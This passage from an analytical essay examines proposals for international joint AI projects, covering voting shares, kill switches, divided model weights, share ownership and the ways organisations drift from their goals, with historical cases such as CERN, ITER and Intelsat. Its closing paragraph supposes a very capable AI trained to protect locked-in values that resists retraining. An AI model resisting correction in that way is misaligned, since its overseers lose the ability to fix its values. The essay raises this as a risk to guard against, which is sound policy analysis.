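| Who holds the 23%, and how it counts | Total | US share | What the US needs from others |
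|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with votes | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Companies, whose shares stay in the total | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points, at least 4.7 of them from other founders |
| Companies, whose shares drop out | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| The same, if the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes either | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

The last row is possible because the proposal's draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member.

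MacAskill probably intended one of the first two rows, since he writes that the United States gets 52% of the votes and that major decisions should constrain it. But the third row is the more natural reading of the draft treaty, which bases votes on equity and gives companies no votes. The third row would also apply on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%.

The United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is barely a two-thirds majority. It would lose that majority if voting countries bought more than one additional point. However, the draft lets a two-thirds majority exclude a country that wants to join, so the United States could turn away any buyer that threatened its position.

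Under the main proposal, the founders' consent would then be the only voting check on the United States. The draft treaty omits that check and requires only two thirds of the vote share, even for amending the treaty. Read this way, it would let the United States rewrite the rules for everyone. MacAskill describes the work as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong, so this may be an oversight. Negotiators could also pass such a clause without noticing the problem, because each of its numbers looks reasonable.

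The founders could put the consent rule into the treaty. They could also copy the original Intelsat, where important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. Under that rule, the United States would need an ally whichever shares counted.

A founder that lost a vote might be unable to leave, because the draft has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a country can generally withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, or all the parties consent.

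### Shutdown switches and divided models

MacAskill wants safeguards beyond voting because he fears that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists. He would put half of them in other founding countries and give the leaders of all founding countries access to kill switches. The draft treaty includes the division of data centres but not the kill switches.

The number of leaders who must agree to shut the project down matters a great deal. If any one of nine could do it alone, and each had a 1% chance each year of doing so by mistake or for selfish reasons, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be 8.6% a year. If six had to agree, the United States and three allies could block any shutdown. A number in between, such as three, might work better.

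The founders would also divide the model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. A standard method called secret sharing can divide a decryption key in this way. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three founders should be able to recover it. Each founder gets a different point on the line y = 7 + 3x: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two founders can draw the line through their points and read off 7 where x is zero. One founder can't, because every possible key has a line that passes through that founder's point. For six founders out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

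This protects a model in storage better than one in use. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the country hosting the computers might be able to copy the model. Some chips have a protected area that would make copying harder, but Brundage noted that a full-size model did not fit in it. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only if this proves technically feasible. Once a government has a copy running on its own machines, the other founders' switches have no effect on it.

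The United States might also refuse these checks. MacAskill argues that joining would benefit the United States because the plan would entrench its dominance while other countries shared the cost and secured the supply of chips. He adds that the other countries' threats need not be very credible if those countries ask for little. But stricter checks would demand more of the United States, so the threats would have to be more credible.

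### Shares instead of a treaty

Under open global investment, AGI companies would sell shares around the world, and the host government, probably the United States, would regulate them and promise not to seize them. Foreign governments could also invest, perhaps up to 20% each. Governments would not need to found a new institution. Supporters argue that property law is older and more robust than anything diplomats could devise quickly, and that rivals who have invested in a company have less reason to sabotage it.

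They also claim that this would be fairer than an American state project. They measure fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and the 96% of people who live elsewhere had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For share ownership worldwide, it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison leaves out treaty projects that would reserve shares for poor countries.

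Owning shares doesn't guarantee influence. In one illustration of the plan, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If a company issued a billion ordinary shares and a million founders' shares, the founders would have half the votes and 0.1% of the profits. Anthropic's public shareholders already have similarly little say. Under the plan, the host government could also still block a product or restrict exports, so a country such as China might invest in the American company and still build its own AGI.

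### A joint project as a condition for ending limits

Another possibility is to limit AI first and create the joint project later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while leaving existing AI in use. One condition for ending the agreement is a globally monitored development project that proceeds "with due caution".

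Finke compared this condition with six alternatives, including a fixed time limit, progress in safety research and an absence of AI accidents. He rated a global project high on how easily countries could verify it, medium on how accurately it would indicate that the danger had passed, and low on precedent and respect for sovereignty. The high rating seems right if countries only need to verify that the project exists. Whether it was run cautiously would be much harder to verify, and companies eager for the limits to end would have a reason to support a project that was joint in name only.

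Finke identifies two further difficulties. First, a joint project reduces the danger only indirectly, by giving its members room to do more safety work, and it would still need rules for when to pause. Second, if the limits could end only once a particular country joined, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

He therefore recommends instead that the limits last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The agreement would not depend on a joint project, though one might follow from it.

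### The case for red lines first

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments might well pay for a new laboratory to catch up with the leading companies, but that it would do little for safety. It argues that a pause combined with a merger of those companies would help a great deal, but that their chief executives would never accept it. The post instead recommends an international treaty with red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

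This assumes that the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe would value a research laboratory more, even one that was behind. The two efforts may not compete much. The reply under the post concedes that they appeal to different audiences, since industrial policymakers in Europe favour a CERN and safety advocates favour an IAEA.

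The historical argument for putting red lines first is weaker than it looks. The post cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, but governments set up the inspection agency, the IAEA, in 1957 and did not agree the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. It also cites the protection of the ozone layer, but Finke points out that the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, contained no binding cuts. The EU's AI Act is a better example because lawmakers passed it before they had settled every technical threshold. These cases suggest that governments can start before they have worked out the details, whether or not they start with red lines.

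The objection is strongest against the European plans, which would let every other developer continue. It is weaker against MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, which would require members to accept an enforceable limit when they joined. That limit is a red line, and if governments could agree to it, they would have most of what the post asks for before hiring any researchers.

### The Kyoto Vision

Governments have found it easier to agree on using AI than on limiting it or building it together. On 4 October 2026, the White House announced that an American-led coalition had endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the United States and 16 other countries promised to give researchers more access to AI tools, data and computing. They also backed new ways of funding science and more support for young scientists.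 As far as the announcement shows, they did not agree to pool their work on AI or to limit it.

Six of MacAskill's nine proposed founders endorsed the document: the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They could agree on a joint statement about advanced AI, but this one didn't require any of them to close a laboratory or accept a vote it might lose. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the initiative, had already told an audience in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported. Intelsat for AGI would need the consent of the US government, which he was speaking for.

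## How the goals changed and which safeguards held

Nobody has run a joint AI project on any of the current designs, so evidence about those designs' safeguards has to come from other efforts. Here are the answers to the four questions for each case. The wartime bomb project, the 1946 plan, CERN and ITER each count as a separate case.

| Case | Purpose | Who could change it | Pressure | What happened |
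|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb project | A bomb for common safety in the war | American and British leaders | Germany's defeat, then peace | Work went on, and Britain lost access |
| 1946 atomic plan | Joint ownership of dangerous nuclear work | Great powers, by agreement | Distrust and an American monopoly | Never began |
| CERN | Open, civilian physics | All members together | War in Ukraine | Purpose intact, Russian agreement ended |
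| ITER | Proof that fusion is feasible | All members together | Costs and national industries | Same purpose, smaller goal, long delays |
| Intelsat | One global satellite network | The US and some allies, later a broader majority | Cables and rival satellites | Network built, then sold with weak supervision |
| Genome project | A free human sequence | The funding agencies | A private competitor | Openness intact, draft before accuracy |
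| OpenAI | AGI that benefits humanity | Directors, subject to two attorneys general | Need for capital | Same broad aim, but with investors |
| Anthropic | Responsible development of AI | Directors, founders and trustees | Competition | Same broad aim, pledge to pause dropped |
| Company agreements | Common limits on AI | Each company for itself | The race | No common limits by early December 2026 |
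| Current designs | Safety, sovereignty or both | Varies, often unspecified | Untested | None adopted as written |

The organisations that lasted mostly kept a broad aim and gave up a more specific goal or commitment. ITER no longer plans to reach ignition, OpenAI now has investors, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause. Keeping a broad aim is weak evidence that an organisation has stayed faithful to its original goals, because such an aim seldom requires anyone to turn down money or accept delays.

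CERN and the genome project each made a specific promise to publish their results, and kept it. Outside scientists relied on those results and would have noticed if either project had stopped publishing. The genome project is better evidence that such a promise can hold, because it faced commercial pressure that CERN never did. But with only a handful of cases, not chosen at random, we can't separate the effect of a rule from lucky circumstances. The cases are more useful for seeing how drift happens.

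### Six routes to drift

Sociologists and political scientists have described several ways an organisation can lose its purpose without anyone proposing to abandon it. One is what Merton called "displacement of goals", in which means become ends. *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957) reprints a 1940 essay that explains how this happens in a bureaucracy. A bureaucracy needs reliable staff, so it trains them to be devoted to its rules. In time they treat the rules as absolute and forget what the rules were for. They then cannot adapt to a case the rule-makers did not foresee, and the habits that make the organisation efficient in general make it fail in that case.

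His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship because the law required five years of continuous residence and the expedition had interrupted his, even though he had spent that time on an American ship.

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, add that an organisation may choose its goals to suit its existing procedures. An observer they cite found that the World Bank drew up development plans from whatever data it already collected. United Nations officials have held elections in countries recovering from war even when the evidence suggested it was too early, because an election had become the accepted sign of success.

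Los Alamos is the closest match among the cases. Almost all the scientists there kept building the bomb after the German threat had gone, although a task, rather than a rule, had replaced the original goal. Merton thought that "pride of craft" makes people resist changes to their work. That fits a laboratory full of excellent physicists, though the war with Japan also gave them a reason to continue.

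Leaders may also come to protect their own positions. The sociologist Robert Michels made this argument in *Political Parties* (1911), after studying socialist parties that believed in democracy but had come under the control of a few officials. A large party needs full-time leaders. They acquire skills, information and control of the party's newspapers, so the members come to depend on them. The leaders depend on the party for their living and status, so they grow cautious about anything that might endanger it, including the revolution it was founded to bring about.

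Anthropic's founders secured their position by taking a special share with 50.1% of the general vote. This may protect the company's mission from impatient shareholders, or the founders from everyone else. The ambiguity would not have surprised Michels, who thought that leaders sincerely come to identify the organisation with themselves. Merton likewise considered it "much too facile" to attribute officials' resistance to change to self-interest alone. The share sale therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's goals have drifted, but it makes the company's purpose depend more on its founders' judgement.

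When an organisation brings in outside interests to win their support, those interests can change its direction. Philip Selznick called this practice cooptation in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region of the American South. Cooptation means "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" to avert a threat (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). The Authority faced hostility from local institutions, so it let agricultural colleges and their allies run its farm programme. It gained their support, but the programme came to favour better-off farmers, and the Authority ended up opposing other federal agencies that helped poor farmers.

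Later research suggests that this also happened outside Tennessee. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* used five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found that parts of their outside networks could shift their work towards more advantaged clients.

OpenAI took in investors to pay for its research. At first they had no say over its directors, but since 2025 shareholders have been able to remove one. A joint AI project might also admit new countries to gain legitimacy, in line with Ngo's argument. Each would then help interpret the project's purpose with its own aims in mind, so the project probably can't be legitimate without some cooptation.

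Success can also cause goals to drift. In 1957 David Sills published a study of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity with a large network of volunteers who raised money to fight polio. An effective vaccine had arrived in 1955, and in 1958 the charity adopted birth defects as a new cause. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) reports a similar theory about international bodies, that staff whose task is complete look for new tasks to justify their jobs, a process called "infinite goal succession".

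The genome project ended when it finished its sequence. Its structure probably made that easier. The partners had paid their own laboratories, which could move on to other work, so there was no large central staff that needed a new goal to keep its jobs. A joint AI project with its own buildings, chips and thousands of employees would be more like the polio charity.

Funders can change what a project pursues without asking it to adopt a new goal. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in 1978 that organisations respond to whoever controls resources they cannot easily get elsewhere. When the US Congress cut funding for ITER in the 1990s, it did not propose a different goal for fusion research, but the project designed a cheaper machine that could not reach ignition. Funders can also protect a goal. The two funders that paid for most of the human sequencing in the genome project wanted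 the data to be free and could refuse to work with anyone who didn't.

Finally, conditions can change while the rules stay the same. Jacob Hacker developed this idea in his work on American social policy, and Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen included it in their 2005 account of gradual institutional change. For example, with inflation at 3% a year, a minimum wage fixed in dollars loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, although nobody has voted to cut it. Opponents can get much of what they want by blocking increases, without needing a majority to repeal it.

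Intelsat's equal-price rule likewise became a handicap once cable companies arrived, although its wording had not changed. A limit on computing power for AI would be even more vulnerable to changing circumstances. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After five years, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would achieve what once took 32 times as many. Under the MAGIC proposal, the limit would fall over time for this reason, but a member that profited from a looser limit could vote against each reduction.

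### Serving several masters

Political scientists call someone who delegates work a principal and whoever does the work an agent. The agent usually has its own aims and knows more about the work, so the principal has to watch it. In a joint project, the principals also have to agree with one another before they can correct the agent. Darren Hawkins and three colleagues edited a 2006 book on how states delegate to international bodies. They distinguished between a group of states that must agree on one set of instructions and several principals that each have a separate arrangement with the same agent.

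The charter of the imaginary three-country laboratory now requires only "appropriate testing". The largest partner would like four weeks of testing before each release, and the others would like eight and twelve. The director wants quick results and chooses five. If the partners can change this only by unanimous vote, the largest one will block any increase. Under that rule, the director could choose any figure from four weeks to twelve without being overruled, because every change would make at least one partner less satisfied.

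The two smaller partners could raise the figure to eight if each partner had one vote and a simple majority decided. If votes are proportional to funding, the largest partner has 60% of them and can block the change, so the director only has to keep that partner content.

Vague wording makes this easier, because each partner can believe the agent is following that partner's version of the agreement. If Truman and Attlee had spelled out their 1945 promise of atomic cooperation, they might not have signed it. Founders often need some vagueness to reach agreement, but it can leave their staff to decide later what the founders agreed on.

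Barnett and Finnemore doubt that principal-agent analysis captures the whole problem, because the analyst has to assume in advance what the agent wants, and an organisation's staff may disagree. At the UN refugee agency, staff on both sides of such a disagreement could appeal to the agency's mission. Lawyers in the protection division have insisted on refugees' legal rights, while regional offices have been more willing to send people home if that might help a peace agreement.

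Many commentators cited by Barnett and Finnemore say the agency gradually lowered its standard. Before 1980 it insisted that refugees return only voluntarily and safely. Later it began to weigh that principle against other goals, such as building peace, and more refugees went home against their will. Barnett and Finnemore compare this with Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, in which engineers came to treat repeated exceptions as normal.

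Having several principals can also weaken the agent. ITER's members kept so much control over their own contributions that its central managers could hardly direct the project. The members of a joint AI project could give their director too much freedom, too little, or both at once, for example by letting the director shorten tests but not choose a supplier.

### How international bodies fare

Two studies give some idea of how common failure is. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. Each had a headquarters and at least three members, and aimed for at least free trade among them. Gray judged the organisations by whether they were active and whether their members traded as much as expected.

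| Condition | Activity | Trade among members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | At least one meeting a year | At or above the expected level | 52% |
| Zombie | Some activity | Below the expected level | 38% |
| Dead | None on record | Not considered | 10% |

The expected level comes from a standard model that predicts trade from the size of two countries' economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. If the model predicts trade worth $100 billion and the members of an active organisation trade only $90 billion, Gray counts the organisation as a zombie that year. The shares are percentages of all the organisations' years combined, and an organisation can move from one condition to another, so the 38% figure does not mean that 38% of the organisations were permanently stuck.

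Because the model predicts what countries would trade without an agreement, an organisation can count as alive without having increased trade. But the test doesn't measure success at anything else. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade after its founding in 1975. It turned to security in 1990, when it intervened in Liberia's civil war, and now has what many observers consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. It looks like a failure only when judged by its founding goal rather than by what its members came to need. Gray controls for such changes of mission in additional tests.

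Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real authority and worked in an attractive city. She measured a city's attractiveness by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for hardship, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50% in Freetown, Sierra Leone. The results held when she accounted for members' wealth and conflicts. They don't prove that good staff keep an organisation alive, but they give some support to the 1946 consultants' expectation that the Atomic Development Authority would depend on its ability to attract able people. The finding is also in tension with Barnett and Finnemore's argument, because the authority to pursue a mission also lets staff reinterpret it.

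Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted deaths in a much wider group, 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its members had dissolved it, let its treaty expire, merged it into another body or replaced it with one that had a significantly different role or membership, or if it had shown no activity for more than ten years. By 2015, 218 of the 561, or 39%, had died.

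The dead organisations lasted 23 years on average, and about half died within 20 years. Large ones are more likely to survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths of major bodies since 1815. A later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, finds that external shocks are a leading cause of death.

In the 1990s, after the Cold War, 17.7% of existing organisations died. If the risk was the same every year, about 1.9% of the remaining organisations died each year. In the following decade only 7.6% died, or about 0.8% a year. A new organisation would have a 32% chance of dying within 20 years at the higher rate and a 15% chance at the lower one.

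Those figures don't measure the chance that a joint AI project would drift from its goals, partly because an organisation's death is not the same as drift. Nearly half of the dead organisations merged or had a successor that took over at least part of their work. A project can also die because it has finished its job, or survive for decades without doing it. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) warns that counting only deaths and formal revisions misses subtler changes inside organisations. In a more recent policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record.

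It is also unclear which organisations an AI project would resemble, since it would be both technical and important to security. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's main model, technical and scientific bodies have a yearly death rate about 40% lower than economic ones, while security bodies have a high rate, particularly if replacement by a successor doesn't count as death. Organisations with more members also last longer, which would count against a small founding group, though this may be because successful organisations attract members. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also concludes that broad mandates help organisations survive, but the statistical support is weak, and her separate measure of scope doesn't clearly show the same effect.

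Time is also a problem. Several of the oldest surviving bodies set standards for things like post, telegraphs and measurements, where a year's delay seldom did much harm. In one year, the members of an AI project might face more decisions that could defeat its purpose than those bodies faced in a decade.

### Judging the safeguards

A purpose clause is most useful if it obliges someone to do something that outsiders can check, as CERN's duty to publish does. Even a vague clause gives critics a standard to quote, and Barnett and Finnemore use this kind of standard to judge whether an organisation is defeating itself. But definite promises also constrain an organisation the most, so they are the first it will want to repeal under pressure. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause but kept its duty to balance several interests, which is much less clear.

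Requiring a supermajority protects an agreement's wording better than it protects how the agreement is applied. CERN's members have amended their Convention only once, probably partly because amendments need everyone's consent. Europe's protection in Intelsat could weaken as new members joined, even if nobody amended the rule. In the example of the five weeks of testing, the high threshold makes it harder for the partners to reverse the director's departure from their original intention.

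The partners could avoid this by making it harder to shorten a test than to restore it. They might require two thirds of the votes to shorten a test, but let any partner with 20% of the votes restore it to the length in the charter. No case tried exactly this rule. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest, since it can delay a release without shareholder approval. A nervous or hostile partner could use the rule to slow everything down.

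A separate guardian needs money that the organisation it supervises can't withhold, enough information to recognise a problem, and the power to stop something. ITSO has lacked both secure funding and enough information in supervising Intelsat. ITER's outside assessors and Anthropic's trustees lack the power to halt anything directly.

OpenAI's Foundation has the best record of these four, because its committee has formally asked for delays and got them. The Foundation's main weakness is that it shares most of its directors with the company and holds most of its wealth in the company's shares. Selznick's theory suggests that a company can also overcome a guardian's resistance by making the guardian feel like a colleague, and no charter can entirely remove that danger.

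Outside enforcement works when the enforcer is stronger than the organisation and has its own reasons to act. Two attorneys general could win concessions from OpenAI because the company needed them not to object to its restructuring. But outside law may also destroy an agreement, as happened when the US Congress passed legislation that reinforced the refusal to share atomic information with Britain.

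The lack of a higher authority is a serious weakness for a project run by governments. Two US states and the courts have authority over OpenAI, but nobody would have authority over the United States in any project it led. The other members would have to enforce the agreement themselves, using things the United States needs, such as chipmaking machines, as leverage, as Britain did with its uranium.

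Intelsat is the one good example of planned renegotiation, and its strongest member expected its lead to shrink. Few founders go further and set an agreement to expire unless the members renew it. Of the 218 organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted as having ended, only four did so because a founding treaty expired. States have much more often left an old body and created a successor. This lets them choose a new purpose openly, but it also lets the strongest of them choose the new partners.

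Compulsory openness has the best record of the safeguards. It worked in the genome project because anyone could see when a sequence was missing, so nobody had to call a vote or accuse anyone. Partners in an AI project could probably publish only evidence about their models, such as test results, incident reports and the length of each safety review. They may be unwilling to publish even that, as METR found when Anthropic withheld evidence from its published review. Openness about safety is therefore likely to be weakest where the commercial or military value is greatest.

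The right to leave gives a partner some influence if the others need what it would take away. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 and got a board decision reversed, and the United States left ITER and later returned to a cheaper version of the project. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, while the departure of a region's dominant power can lead to reform. So a threat to leave is probably most effective when it comes from the strongest member, whose influence the other safeguards are supposed to limit.

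Weaker members may have no programme of their own to return to if they leave. Britain had paused its own bomb programme to join the American one, and every member of an exclusive AI project would be in that position. The founders could make leaving easier by letting each member keep some chips and trained staff. This would protect members from one another, but a member that left with those resources could restart the race, and better drafting of the agreement would not remove that conflict.

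### The case against locking a purpose in

Making a shared goal permanent can also be a mistake, because the founders may have chosen the wrong purpose, or one that was right only for a few years. Intelsat set out to build a single global network. If its members had been unable to change that goal, they might have spent the 1970s trying to suppress regional satellites that served people well. The West African organisation would have been less useful if its founders had confined it to trade. The wartime atomic partnership's purpose was too narrow, because its founding agreement included almost nothing about what the partners owed each other in peacetime.

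Anthropic gave the same kind of reason for dropping its pledge, arguing that keeping it could defeat its purpose. That could be true of some organisation, whether or not it is true of Anthropic. An organisation that can never revise a rule has no way to respond when following the rule no longer serves its purpose, which is the condition Merton described.

How much this matters depends on who would make the changes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the founders' purpose is seriously wrong. Locking it in keeps that risk at 20%. Suppose that later members, if allowed to change the purpose, would correct a bad one 70% of the time but spoil a good one 30% of the time. The chance of ending up with a bad purpose is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 30%, so locking is better. If better procedures cut the chance of spoiling a good purpose to 10%, the total falls to 14%, and flexibility is better. The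 two options are equally risky when the chance of spoiling a good purpose is 17.5%.

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the better the partners are at preventing selfish changes, the more safely they can allow honest ones. The calculation also treats all bad purposes as equally harmful. If a later majority might use the project to dominate everyone else, the partners should accept quite a high risk of being stuck with an imperfect purpose to prevent that.

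Founders can also fix some terms and leave others open, as CERN's founders did when they fixed its purpose but left its programme open to change. The founders of an AI project could entrench a few prohibitions, such as a ban on using the project's AI to attack a member, along with each member's right to information and to advance notice of changes. They could require the members to reconsider everything else at regular intervals. This would leave room for correction while making it difficult for anyone to change the project unnoticed.

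AI creates a risk of lock-in that CERN and Intelsat never faced. MacAskill's plan would let a two-thirds majority, with the founders' consent, decide what values to train into the project's AI. Members can amend a treaty as long as they are still in charge, but if they trained a very capable AI to protect a set of values and it resisted retraining, no later vote could correct their mistake. Those values would also bind everyone outside the project and everyone born afterwards, none of whom had a vote.
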